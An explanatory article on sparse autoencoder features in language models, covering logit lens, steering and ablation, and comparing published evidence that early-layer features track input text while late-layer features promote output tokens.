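# Input-aligned and output-aligned sparse autoencoder features across the layers of language models

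## What a sparse autoencoder feature reads and what it writes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that splits a language model's internal activity into many components, called features. In the models examined so far, features from early layers mostly track the text the model has just read, while features from late layers mostly track the words it is about to produce. Features that researchers pick for their effect on the output also work better for changing what the model writes.

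*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives each feature two scores. The input score measures how well a feature matches the tokens that activate it, and the output score measures how strongly it promotes the tokens it points to. Few features rank high on both. Features with a high input score and a low output score are input-aligned, and those with the reverse are output-aligned. The distinction matters for finding where a model holds representations that direct its behaviour rather than describe what it has read.

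### The residual stream and the two ends of the model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up a vector for each token in an embedding matrix, and each layer in a stack then changes that vector. An output matrix, also called the unembedding matrix, turns the final vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the model makes it as the next token.

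At each token position, all the layers in between work on the same running vector, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. A layer "reads" from the stream by taking a linear projection of it, and "writes" to the stream by adding a new vector. Each layer does this twice, once with an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and once with an MLP block, which works on each position separately. At any depth, the stream is the original embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added. Halfway through the layers, this sum contains both traces of the text and the beginnings of a prediction, without labels to distinguish them.

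A model with no layers would multiply the embedding directly by the output matrix, so at best it could learn which token tends to follow which. Elhage and colleagues give the example that "Obama" often follows "Barack". They conclude that the output matrix should not be the inverse of the embedding matrix, since a model that turned "Barack" back into "Barack" would predict badly.

Some models still use one matrix to both embed and unembed tokens, which is known as tying the embeddings. *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2024) lists tied embeddings for every size of the model. *Gemma* (2024), the report on the previous generation, gives smaller model size as the reason for sharing. In the 2B version of Gemma 2, the shared matrix has 590 million parameters, more than a fifth of the model's total, so a second matrix would make the model much larger. Llama-3.1-8B, the other main model discussed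 here, uses two separate matrices.

In a model with tied embeddings, the direction that represents "primary" as an input also raises the logit of "primary" as an output. When projected through the output matrix, a vector that only holds the current word will therefore look like a prediction that the same word comes next. In an untied model the two directions can differ, so the same projection may show nothing recognisable.

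### The autoencoder

Take the residual stream vector x at one layer and one token position. An SAE encodes it and then rebuilds it:

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

Here a is a list of activations, one per feature, and x̂ is the rebuilt vector. The list is much longer than x, but the function σ sets most entries to zero, so only a few features are active on any token. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) uses a σ that zeroes every value below a threshold learned for that feature. Training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the number of active features.

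Each feature thus has two directions, an encoder direction (a row of W_enc) and a decoder direction (a column of W_dec). The SAE computes the feature's activation by taking the dot product of the encoder direction with x, adding a bias and applying σ. It then multiplies the decoder direction by this activation and adds the result to the rebuilt vector.

Gemma Scope covers every layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B. Its smaller SAEs have about 16,400 features and encode vectors of 2,304 numbers in the 2B model and 3,584 in the 9B model. *Llama Scope* (2024) provides SAEs with 32,000 or 128,000 features for every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Its activation function σ keeps only a limited number of the largest activations.

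A feature's encoder and decoder directions are similar but not identical. Lieberum and colleagues start training with each encoder direction equal to its decoder direction, then let the two diverge. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) measured the cosine similarity between them, which is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for vectors at right angles. It averages about 0.8 in Gemma-2-9B, falls to about 0.55 in the early layers, and is well below the Gemma values throughout Llama-3.1-8B. Some divergence is to be expected, because sixteen thousand directions cannot all be at right angles in a space of 3,584 dimensions, and an encoder that copied the decoder would therefore also respond to overlapping features.

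The field's vocabulary can give the impression that a feature takes in one thing and puts out another, as a neuron in an MLP block does. In *Query Lens*, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026) borrow the terms "key" and "value" from work on MLP blocks and apply them to the encoder and decoder directions. Liu and Deng describe the encoder as reading from the residual stream and the decoder as writing into it.

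Researchers train an SAE to copy activations that the model already produces, and the model runs exactly the same without it. An MLP block adds something new to the residual stream, but when an SAE adds a decoder direction to its reconstruction x̂, it estimates something that was already in the activation x. The encoder and decoder both concern the same vector at the same layer, so nothing passes from an input to an output inside the feature itself. As Liu and Deng put it, features inherit whatever function the activations have.

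So the two "sides" of a feature have to lie elsewhere. The input side is what earlier layers did, given the text, to put this direction into the stream. The output side is what later layers and the output matrix do with it once it is there. Lee and colleagues express both as products. Suppose that one changes the input tokens slightly, or the feature's activation slightly. Then, roughly:

change in activation = (encoder direction) × (earlier layers) × (embedding matrix) × (change in input)

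change in logits = (output matrix) × (later layers) × (decoder direction) × (change in activation)

Each block in these products contributes a factor of the form I + J. The identity I represents the stream carrying the vector forward unchanged, and J the block's response to that vector. J depends on the text the model is processing, so a feature's output side can differ from one sentence to the next even though its decoder direction is fixed.

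### Logit lens, steering and ablation

The cheapest way to guess at the output side is to skip the later layers. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced for GPT-2 in the post *interpreting GPT*, takes a vector from the middle of the model and projects it through the output matrix as if it were the final one. Applied to a decoder direction d, it computes

ℓ(d) = W_unembedᵀ LN(d)

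where LN is the normalisation that the model performs just before the output matrix. The result is a score for each token in the vocabulary. Arad and colleagues keep the top 20, which are the feature's lens tokens. No text is needed, and the activation does not matter either, because a larger activation multiplies all the scores by the same amount and leaves their order alone.

In the terms of Lee and colleagues, the logit lens treats each later block as the identity, so it captures a feature's direct effect but drops its indirect effect, which is everything later blocks do in response. This omission should make the lens least accurate in early layers, where the most blocks remain. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) also found the logit lens unreliable on BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and noted that a model may represent the same feature differently at different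 layers.

The normalisation step is a smaller concern. The model normalises the whole stream, whereas the lens normalises one direction in isolation, which Liu and Deng acknowledge is an approximation. Gemma 2's normalisation divides a vector by its size and then rescales each coordinate by a fixed amount, so the approximation mostly affects the apparent size of a feature's direct effect, not which tokens rank highest.

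Steering and ablation run the later layers instead of skipping them. To steer, a researcher raises one feature's activation while the model is processing a prompt, then lets the model continue from the altered vector. Arad and colleagues replace the activation a_i with a_i + s·a_max, where a_max is the largest activation of any feature at that point and s is a steering factor they choose. They then decode the altered activations and replace the original vector with the result, which includes any reconstruction error from the SAE. To ablate a feature, Liu and Deng set its activation to zero, which amounts to subtracting the activation times the decoder direction from the stream, and then measure what changes downstream.

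Ablation shows what a feature contributed on a text where it was active. Steering can push a feature far beyond any value it takes on ordinary text, so a dramatic result may be weak evidence of its usual role. Both methods manipulate the decoder direction, so neither can test a claim about what activates the feature, a point Liu and Deng make about ablation. Testing such a claim requires varying the text or looking at many texts to see where the feature is active.

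### An example in two dimensions

This example uses a tied model whose stream has only two coordinates, and it leaves out normalisation and biases. The vector for "primary" is (1, 0) and the vector for "school" is (0, 1). One SAE feature has the unit vector d = (0.6, 0.8) as both its encoder and decoder direction.

The model reads the word "primary". The embedding supplies (1, 0) and earlier layers add (2, 4), so the stream at that position is now (3, 4), which is 5d, where d = (0.6, 0.8). The encoder takes the dot product of the stream with d, 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, so the feature's activation is 5. The decoder then rebuilds the stream as 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4).

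Suppose no layers remain. The output matrix gives "primary" a logit of 3 and "school" a logit of 4. If those were the only two words in the vocabulary, "school" would have a probability of about 73% as the next word. Ablating the feature subtracts (3, 4) from the stream and leaves (0, 0), so both logits fall to 0 and the two words become equally likely. Steering the activation up from 5 to 10 gives a stream of (6, 8) and raises the probability of "school" to about 88%.

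Someone who collects the texts that activate this feature finds the word "primary" every time and names the feature after it, while someone who watches the logits sees that the logit for "school" changes most and names the feature after that word. Both names are correct, because the first describes what put the direction in the stream and the second describes the effect it has there.

Either of the two names can also change without the other. Suppose that earlier layers also produce (3, 4) after the word "elementary". The description of what activates the feature then has to widen, but the feature's effect on the logits does not change. Now suppose instead that the earlier layers stay as they were, and a new later layer reads the first coordinate and adds twice its value to the second. The stream (3, 4) becomes (3, 10), and ablating the feature now lowers the logit of "school" by 10, with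 4 coming directly from the feature and 6 through the new layer. The feature is still active on the same texts. Its lens scores also stay at 0.6 for "primary" and 0.8 for "school", although each unit of activation now adds 2 to the logit of "school".

Arad and colleagues report a real feature of this sort, number 9508 at layer 8 in one of their Gemma-2 SAEs. It is strongly active on "primary", and its top five lens tokens are all spellings of "primary", as one might expect in a tied model when an early feature represents the current word. But when they steer strongly with it on the prompt "She saw a", the model mostly repeats "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". "School" is not among the top five lens tokens, so the effect probably comes from later layers, which have learned what tends to follow "primary". With medium steering, the model writes about a teacher responsible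 for teaching a woman's son. Arad and colleagues mark that sentence as showing no steering effect, which fits their measure of success, a count of lens tokens in the generated text, but someone who had named the feature after "school" might well have counted it as an effect.

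## Evidence from testing written descriptions of features

An SAE has thousands of features per layer, too many for people to read through, so researchers usually have a language model name them. The standard method is to show the model text that strongly activates a feature and ask what the examples have in common. For the "primary" feature above, this would probably give the name "primary" and miss that strong steering makes the model under study write "school". To find out how often such names are misleading, researchers have written descriptions from both kinds of evidence and checked them against both the text that activates a feature and the text it produces.

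### Early doubts about names from activating text

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested explanations that OpenAI researchers had generated with GPT-4 for single MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 neurons from those whose explanations GPT-4 had scored highest. On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the test sentences that matched its explanation, and the explanation covered only 50% of the cases where the neuron was active. One neuron explained as "days of the week" was active on a sentence about Wednesday but not on one about Thursday.

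Huang and colleagues then tested whether the model uses these neurons as the explanations imply. In one task, they ran the model on "The year after 2023 is" but set some neurons to the values they had on "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons represent the year, the model should answer 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 explanations changed the answer about as often as neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen because their activation closely tracked the relevant tokens did much better, so the explanations were at least partly at fault. Single neurons may also be the wrong unit to explain, since they found no task in which changing just one neuron changed the model's behaviour.

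Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, define an output feature as an SAE feature that causes some easily described property of the model's output. Their example, from layer 32 of Gemma-2 9B, makes the model write words about reputation. It is active where such words are likely to come next, and those places have little else in common. When a model used a description of the feature's activating text to tell active passages from inactive ones, the description scored only 0.6, while random descriptions score about 0.5. Paulo and colleagues argue that such low scores should be common for output features, because describing this kind of feature by its inputs requires approximating whatever computation leads the model to expect a word about reputation, even though the feature's effect is simple.

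To measure effects, they amplify a feature on ten prompts and show Llama-3.1 8B the tokens whose probability rose most. Llama writes a description, z. They then amplify the feature on thirty other prompts, let the model continue for up to eight tokens, and compute

S = average of log p(z | amplified text) − average of log p(z | ordinary text)

where p(z | text) is the probability that Llama assigns to the description after reading the text. A high S means that the amplified text makes the description much easier to guess.

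Paulo and colleagues compared S with the fuzzing score of a separate description, written from activating text. In fuzzing, a model receives sentences with some tokens marked and uses the description to judge which markings are right. At layer 32, the two scores had a slight negative correlation, so features with poor input descriptions tended to have somewhat more describable effects. Features from an untrained SAE had lower values of S, as did real features with shuffled descriptions, so S seems to measure something about the feature. But each feature had two different descriptions, each tested in only one way, so the correlation cannot show how well a description of a feature's inputs predicts its effects, or the reverse.

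### Three ways to write a description

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for describing features. In each method, an explainer model, GPT-4o mini, writes a short description of a feature from evidence about it. The methods differ only in the evidence they give the model.

**MaxAct** is the standard procedure for writing feature descriptions. Researchers run a large dataset through the model, record where the feature is active, and give the explainer the sentences with the highest activations, sometimes with a few weaker examples. For SAE features, Gur-Arieh and colleagues took descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public database of features. As a check, they regenerated 1,080 of these descriptions, and the new ones did about equally well.

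**VocabProj** applies the logit lens to the feature's decoder direction. The explainer receives the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens and must find a common theme. In small trials, Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tried the encoder direction and a projection onto the input embedding, but they kept the decoder direction and the output matrix, which did best overall.

**TokenChange** runs the model on 32 random prompts of 32 tokens each, first normally and then with the feature clamped at a high activation. The explainer receives the 20 tokens whose logits increased most on average and the 20 whose logits decreased most. TokenChange captures the feature's indirect effects through later layers, which VocabProj leaves out.

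Gur-Arieh and colleagues also combined the methods in two ways. A raw ensemble gives the explainer all the evidence at once, and a concatenated ensemble joins the finished descriptions.

MaxAct requires by far the most computation. For all the MLP features in Gemma-2 2B, it takes an estimated total of about 3.9 × 10¹⁶ operations, even with a fairly small dataset of 25,000 sequences, compared with 2.8 × 10¹⁴ for VocabProj and 9.9 × 10¹³ for TokenChange. But VocabProj and TokenChange can only describe what tokens can express, and a feature that tracks a token's position in the text, for example, may have no informative list of words.

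### The two tests

For the input test, another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, reads a description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five neutral ones. The feature's activation on a sentence is its highest value on any token. The description passes if

mean activation on the five activating sentences > mean activation on the five neutral sentences

This standard is lenient because a feature passes if it is active on a single word in one of the five sentences and silent on the neutral ones. It is also strict, because a feature that is silent on all ten sentences fails. SAE features are silent on most text, so an irrelevant description will usually fail. An ordinary neuron is rarely at exactly zero, so an irrelevant description of one should pass about half the time. This makes scores for neurons and SAE features hard to compare.

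The output test starts from three open-ended prompts, such as "I think". The model continues each prompt for up to 25 tokens while the feature is clamped at one of four values, two positive and two negative, which gives twelve texts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues produce two more sets of twelve, one for each of two randomly chosen features. A judge model, again GPT-4o mini, reads the description and all three sets and picks the set that it judges to belong to the feature. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

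Different features need different clamping values to have the same effect, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues choose each value to shift the model's next-token probabilities by a fixed amount, a KL divergence of 0.25 or 0.5 from the unclamped probabilities. (KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another.) With a divergence of 1, results were similar but the text degenerated, in one case repeating the word "purchase".

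Gur-Arieh and colleagues print a set of texts for a feature with the description "urgent global issues such as epidemics and invasions". With positive clamping, the model writes about a contagious new epidemic and an invasion of worms in a barn. With negative clamping, it writes about two films from the 1990s and about user expectations for software windows, which would not help a judge identify the feature. Half of each set may therefore be little more than noise. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the output test fairly noisy, and they did not separate the concepts a feature promotes from those it suppresses.

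Human checks broadly support the tests. Three graduate students did the judge's task on 100 features, and the judge model was good enough to replace them according to a standard statistical procedure. Six students also rated descriptions of 100 Gemma-2 features. They preferred MaxAct for describing what activates a feature, VocabProj for describing its effects, and an ensemble for describing both, although VocabProj's lead on effects was smaller than in the judge model's results. The ratings of what activates a feature may favour MaxAct because its descriptions came from the same activation data that the students saw.

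*SAEExplainer* (2026) later used both tests to evaluate descriptions, under the names Input Score and Output Score. These are easily confused with the scores of Arad and colleagues, which rate the feature itself and involve no written description.

### Results

Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled 40 features per layer from every SAE, giving 4,160 features in Gemma-2 2B, 2,560 in Llama-3.1 8B and 2,880 in GPT-2 small. They added 2,560 MLP neurons from Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, 80 per layer. Some of the SAEs reconstruct the residual stream, and others reconstruct the output of an MLP block. The tables give the percentage of descriptions that passed, averaged over layers, with 95% confidence intervals. "Raw" and "joined" are the two ensembles of all three methods.

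**Input test**

| Features | MaxAct | VocabProj | TokenChange | Raw | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, residual | 56.6 ± 2.2 | 50.1 ± 2.2 | 44.7 ± 2.2 | 66.6 ± 2.1 | 57.7 ± 2.2 |
| Gemma-2 2B, MLP | 50.4 ± 2.2 | 20.9 ± 1.8 | 22.3 ± 1.8 | 55.7 ± 2.2 | 31.6 ± 2.1 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, residual | 30.3 ± 2.7 | 18.2 ± 2.2 | 21.4 ± 2.4 | 36.0 ± 2.8 | 28.5 ± 2.6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, MLP | 56.4 ± 2.9 | 20.2 ± 2.3 | 25.4 ± 2.5 | 62.7 ± 2.8 | 39.1 ± 2.8 |
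| GPT-2 small, residual | 44.4 ± 2.3 | 23.7 ± 2.0 | 25.4 ± 2.1 | 60.4 ± 2.3 | 42.4 ± 2.3 |
| GPT-2 small, MLP | 39.7 ± 2.9 | 6.3 ± 1.4 | 6.1 ± 1.4 | 50.2 ± 2.9 | 24.4 ± 2.5 |
| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, neurons | 85.6 ± 1.4 | 71.2 ± 1.8 | 74.0 ± 1.7 | 86.2 ± 1.3 | 84.9 ± 1.4 |

**Output test (chance is 33.3)**

| Features | MaxAct | VocabProj | TokenChange | Raw | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, residual | 49.2 ± 2.2 | 56.5 ± 2.2 | 54.9 ± 2.2 | 64.9 ± 2.1 | 66.9 ± 2.1 |
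| Gemma-2 2B, MLP | 35.1 ± 2.1 | 37.2 ± 2.1 | 40.3 ± 2.2 | 48.7 ± 2.2 | 49.9 ± 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, residual | 71.8 ± 2.6 | 64.2 ± 2.8 | 72.0 ± 2.6 | 71.2 ± 2.6 | 75.4 ± 2.5 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, MLP | 49.6 ± 2.9 | 48.2 ± 2.9 | 53.1 ± 2.9 | 51.6 ± 2.9 | 55.5 ± 2.9 |
| GPT-2 small, residual | 44.1 ± 2.3 | 42.8 ± 2.3 | 43.4 ± 2.3 | 47.2 ± 2.4 | 46.9 ± 2.4 |
| GPT-2 small, MLP | 34.0 ± 2.8 | 38.3 ± 2.9 | 36.5 ± 2.8 | 37.1 ± 2.8 | 37.2 ± 2.8 |
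| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, neurons | 36.9 ± 1.9 | 45.8 ± 1.9 | 43.8 ± 1.9 | 41.8 ± 1.9 | 44.6 ± 1.9 |

On the input test, MaxAct scores higher than both output-based methods in every row. This is expected because the explainer is given sentences that activate the feature. On the output test, the output-based methods score higher for the residual features of Gemma-2, with 56.5 and 54.9 against 49.2 for MaxAct. They also have an advantage on this test, particularly TokenChange, whose evidence comes from the same kind of intervention as the test.

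Some of the judge's correct answers may be lucky guesses. If the judge recognises the right set for a share r of the features and guesses among the three sets for the rest, its expected score is r + (1 − r)/3. By this rough estimate, descriptions from activating text, which score 49.2%, identify the steered output for only about 24% of the residual features in Gemma-2. The share is about 35% for VocabProj, which scores 56.5%, and about 50% for the joined ensemble, which has the best score at 66.9%. For MLP features, MaxAct's score of 35.1% is indistinguishable from chance.

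Gur-Arieh and colleagues' results do not fully support their claim that output-based methods do best on the output test across all models and feature types. VocabProj scores higher than MaxAct in four of the seven rows of their table, but more than seven points lower for Llama-3.1's residual features. TokenChange scores higher than MaxAct in six rows, though its lead for those same Llama features is a negligible 0.2 points.

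The Llama result matters because it comes from a large sample in one of the two models that most later work relies on. One possible explanation is that activating text also contains information about output. If a feature is active just before the model writes about reputation, its examples will include the words about reputation that follow, and the explainer can use them. Many features may also promote the topic that they respond to, so that one description fits both their input and their output. In either case, a good score for MaxAct on the output test means that someone could have found the feature's output role by reading the activating text, not that the feature lacks one.

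The residual features of Gemma-2 are also unusual on the input test, where VocabProj comes within seven points of MaxAct. In every other row for SAE features, VocabProj is at least twelve points behind. Tied embeddings could explain only part of this difference. They can put the current word among a feature's lens tokens, but GPT-2 small also ties its embeddings, and VocabProj trails by about twenty points there.

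The ensembles give the clearest evidence that a feature's activating text and its promoted tokens hold different information. The raw ensemble beats all three single methods on the input test in every row, and the joined ensemble beats them on the output test in five of seven rows. If the two sources always contained the same information, combining them should not help so much. The exact margins are less certain, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that both the output-based methods and the ensembles were sensitive to the wording of the explainer's prompt.

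### When two descriptions of one feature differ

Gur-Arieh and colleagues read and compared the MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions of 100 Gemma-2 features, half from MLP layers and half from the residual stream. They judged 41% of the pairs to be similar. In another 23%, the VocabProj tokens pointed to a broader version of the concept in the activating text (abstraction). For example, one feature was active on text about bird species and wildlife, and its VocabProj tokens suggested birdwatching. In 23%, the descriptions covered different aspects that made sense together (composition), and in 13% they had no clear relation.

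Feature 5635 in an MLP SAE at layer 19 is an example of composition. MaxAct describes it as references to political events and milestones, and VocabProj as concepts related to the measurement of time. According to Gur-Arieh's blog version of the paper, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, the feature is most active on words such as "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral", and the tokens it promotes include "week", "day" and "year". These words and tokens combine in phrases like "election year" and "inauguration day".

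This is the same relation as between "primary" and "school", but here the promoted words appear among the feature's own lens tokens, because at layer 19 of 26 few layers are left to change the result. The feature also has a good input description, so a feature late in the model can have both an input role and an output role.

The share of all features whose two sides agree is probably lower than 41%, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues only considered descriptions that had passed both tests. Such descriptions are more likely to belong to features whose sides have something in common.

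### Descriptions for features with no known inputs

MaxAct needs text that activates a feature, and for some features no such text has been found. These "dead" features make up as much as 29% of some Gemma-2 SAEs. VocabProj and TokenChange can still describe them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used these descriptions, and the tokens they were based on, to build prompts that might activate 1,850 dead features. For each feature, they tried 150 sentences written by Gemini and 1,450 short sequences of those tokens.

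The prompts activated 491 residual features, reported as 62%, and 85 MLP features, reported as 9.1%. These percentages imply totals of about 790 and 930, which together fall somewhat short of 1,850. One revived feature, at layer 23, had a VocabProj description about gaming and players. A line about "Player Agency" and branching narratives activated it, and amplifying it made the model write about game tutorials, bowling and a console football game.

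Some features appear dead only because of the text used to test them. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the features in a large Gemma-2 9B SAE were never active over ten million tokens of web text. With text closer to the SAE's training data, the figure fell to 1%.

It is less clear how much the revivals show about the link between the two sides. For 423 of the 576 revived features, the successful prompt was just the beginning-of-text marker followed by a single token. That token could have come from either end of the feature's list, so the feature may suppress it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also describe no control with tokens from outside the list, so it is hard to know how many features would have responded to almost any unusual prompt. The difference between 62% and 9.1% is more informative, since the same procedure produced both. It fits the input test, where VocabProj did much better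 on Gemma-2's residual features than on its MLP features. A residual feature can represent a word that the stream still carries from the input, whereas an MLP feature represents something that the block has just added.

### What the tests show about depth

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also break their results down by depth, in three groups of layers per model (0–7, 8–16 and 17–25 in Gemma-2 2B). They report that VocabProj does worse on the output test in early layers and gradually improves in later ones. However, the test cannot show that early features have little influence on output.

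VocabProj relies on the logit lens, which should be least accurate in early layers, so a low score there may just reflect a wrong description of the feature's effect.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues clamp every feature, whatever its depth, until the next-token probabilities have moved by the same amount. An early feature in this test therefore changes the immediate output as much as a late one does. The differences between depths are in whether a description written from 100 lens tokens matches that change. The groups are also fairly small. With 40 features per layer, each Gemma-2 group contains 320 or 360 features from a given SAE, which implies a confidence interval of about five points either way.

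The intervention scores of Paulo and colleagues are better evidence on this point, because their descriptions start from tokens whose probability actually rose when the whole model ran. These scores also increase with depth in Gemma-2 9B and are small throughout the early layers. Paulo and colleagues attribute the rise to late features being closer to the output. Proximity alone doesn't explain it, however, since random directions had no describable effect even in late layers. Late features seem to tend to have effects that can be described in a few words, while early features mostly do not, at least within the eight tokens that the scorer reads.

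These tests do not support the other half of the layerwise claim, that input descriptions fit early layers best. Paulo and colleagues scored descriptions of activating text across the layers of Gemma-2 9B and found that scores were lowest in the earliest layers and roughly constant after the first few. So in that model, late features are about as easy to describe by their inputs as middle-layer features are, and easier to describe by their outputs. Early features look input-aligned mainly because their effects are hard to describe.

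Neurons can have a strong effect on a model's output even when that effect is hard to describe. When Huang and colleagues swapped the values of whole groups of MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, the first layer had some of the strongest effects on the model's answers, and about a fifth of its neurons accounted for 80% of the effect. In the middle and later layers, they had to swap neurons in several consecutive layers to get any effect. The first-layer neurons help give the later layers information about which word is in the input, such as the year in "The year after 2023 is". Changing that word changes the answer, but no fixed list of promoted tokens would describe what those neurons do, because their effect depends on the question.

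## Evidence from scoring features layer by layer

A written description depends on two more language models, one to write it and one to judge it, and either can make mistakes. Arad and colleagues avoid using either model by treating a feature's 20 lens tokens as its description. They then check whether those tokens appear where the feature is active and whether amplifying the feature makes the model produce them. Each check gives the feature a score, and they computed both scores at every layer of two models.

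### The input score

For each feature, Arad and colleagues took between 20 and 100 strongly activating sentences from Neuronpedia. In each sentence they picked the token with the highest activation. If T is the collection of these tokens and ℓ is the list of lens tokens, then

S_in = (number of tokens in T that are also in ℓ) / (number of tokens in T)

The "primary" feature, number 9508 at layer 8, has an input score of 0.822, which would correspond to 37 matches out of 45. The 45 is a fairly safe guess. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions 45 Neuronpedia examples for another feature from the same collection of SAEs, and nearly all the non-zero input scores that Arad and colleagues print are multiples of 1/45. T must therefore include repeats, since "primary" does not have 45 different spellings.

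A feature scores high only if it is active on a few words and the lens returns those same words. A high score is therefore good evidence that the feature tracks particular words in the text. A low score could mean that the feature has no regular input, or that its lens tokens describe something other than its input. For example, a feature that is active only on "San" and whose lens tokens are "Francisco", "Diego" and "Antonio" would have an input score of 0, even though its input is very regular.

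### The output score

For the output score, Arad and colleagues run the model on the prompt "In my experience," and then run it again with the feature amplified by a steering factor of 10. After each run, they find the lens token that ranks highest among the model's predictions for the next token. If r is its rank, p its probability and |V| the size of the vocabulary, then

P = (1 − r/|V|) × p

S_out = P(with steering) − P(without steering)

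Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. If the highest-ranked lens token after steering is at rank 2 with a probability of 0.2, the rank factor is 1 − 2/256,000 = 0.999992 and P is 0.199998. At rank 10, the token's probability can be at most 0.1, because nine other tokens are at least as probable. The rank factor is then 0.99996, so a probability of 0.05 gives a P of 0.049998.

The rank factor has little effect because a token at rank r has a probability of at most 1/r, so the factor can lower P by at most 1/|V|, or about 0.000004. The unsteered P is also close to zero for most features, since few lens lists contain a word that is likely to follow "In my experience,". Arad and colleagues therefore suggest skipping the unsteered run. The output score is then approximately the probability of a single token when the feature is strongly steered.

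The output score is measured with very strong steering, at ten times the largest activation of any feature at that position. Arad and colleagues often choose a much smaller factor when they look for the best balance between steering and fluency. For three features with output scores between 0.142 and 0.734, the best factors were 6, 4 and 1.6. At a factor of 10, the model may well just repeat one word, so the output score is better for screening features than for measuring their usual effect.

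Counting only one token also favours features with a narrow effect. If steering puts 90% of the probability on one spelling of one word, the score is about 0.9. If it spreads the same 90% evenly over 18 lens tokens, the score is about 0.05, although the feature affects the next token just as strongly. A feature that makes the text more formal or switches it into French would probably spread its effect over even more tokens, with most of the effect falling outside the list.

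### The profile across layers

Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features at random from each layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B, using the smaller Gemma Scope SAEs for the residual stream. The models have 26 and 42 layers, so this gave 2,600 and 4,200 features. They plot the median of each score at each layer, with a band that covers the middle half of the features.

In the first half of both models, the typical feature has a high input score and an output score near zero. From about 66% of the models' depth onward, input scores are near zero and output scores are much higher. Between these regions, in roughly layers 13 to 17 of the 2B model and 21 to 27 of the 9B model, both scores are low. Arad and colleagues suggest that features there may have intermediate roles, neither tied to the input nor strongly promoting an output. They also cite earlier work in which individual neurons that promote particular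 next tokens appear only after about half of the model's depth.

Individual features differ from these medians. In the 2B model, one feature at layer 16 (62% relative depth) looks like a typical early feature, with an input score of 0.8, an output score of 0, and lens tokens such as "exposure" and "Exposed". Output scores are low overall, with about 60% of features below 0.01.

The scores also do not measure how much influence a feature has. An output score near zero could mean that the push had little effect, or that it had a large effect on tokens outside the lens list, as with the "primary" feature.

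### "Primary" and "hair"

Arad and colleagues contrast the "primary" feature, 9508, with feature 8827 at layer 22 of the same model. The top five lens tokens of 8827 are all forms of "hair", just as those of 9508 are all spellings of "primary". The two lists alone give no reason to expect the features to behave differently.

Feature 8827 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.808. None of the tokens that activate it most strongly is on its list, and amplifying it after "In my experience," makes one of the "hair" tokens about 81% probable. Feature 9508 has an output score of 0.000005.

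With weak steering on the prompt "She saw a", the model writes about a woman in black clothes in the distance, whichever feature is used. With a well-chosen factor, 8827 makes it write about "a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess". With a higher factor, the model repeats "hair", whereas strong steering with 9508 makes it repeat "school". Both features can therefore take over the output completely, but the late feature produces its own lens tokens, while the early one produces a word that tends to follow its lens tokens. Only the first effect counts towards the output score.

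The "hair" feature has an input score of 0, but a reader might still find the words that activate it easy to describe. Because the feature predicts "hair", it is presumably active on words that come before it, such as "blonde" or "curly". These words would contribute nothing to the input score because they are not forms of "hair".

### Features that score high on both

Arad and colleagues plot the two scores against each other and find that most features have one score near zero. A few score high on both. Arad and colleagues call these hybrid features and list five from Gemma-2 2B. The last column gives a lens token that appears in the text the model wrote under steering.

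| Layer | Feature | Input score | Output score | Top lens token | Token in steered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6824 | 0.911 | 0.126 | have | been |
| 13 | 9105 | 0.778 | 0.387 | entered | into |
| 17 | 15607 | 0.867 | 0.354 | long | term |
| 18 | 6820 | 0.867 | 0.215 | contact | lenses |
| 20 | 448 | 0.867 | 0.299 | missions | statement |

Steering with feature 6820 produces text full of "lenses", which often follows "contact", and steering with feature 6824 produces "I believe the answer been found so far". These hybrid features therefore don't make the model write the word they are active on, as one might expect.

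The two scores are high because of different tokens on the same list. Most of the lens tokens of 6820 are forms of "contact" in several languages, which match the text that activates it. "Lenses" is 18th on the list and probably accounts for the output score. If Arad and colleagues had kept 15 lens tokens instead of 20, 6820 would probably have counted as an ordinary input-aligned feature. Conversely, the "primary" feature might have been a hybrid if "school" had been on its list, but its tiny output score makes it very unlikely that "school" was there.

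To test whether this is a general pattern, Arad and colleagues measured how strongly the generated tokens are associated with each feature's top lens token. They used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ]

If two words each make up one in 1,000 words of a text, they would occur together by chance about once in a million. If they actually occur together once in 10,000, the ratio of actual to expected frequency is 100 and the PMI is positive. A PMI of zero means that they occur together as often as chance predicts, and a negative PMI means less often.

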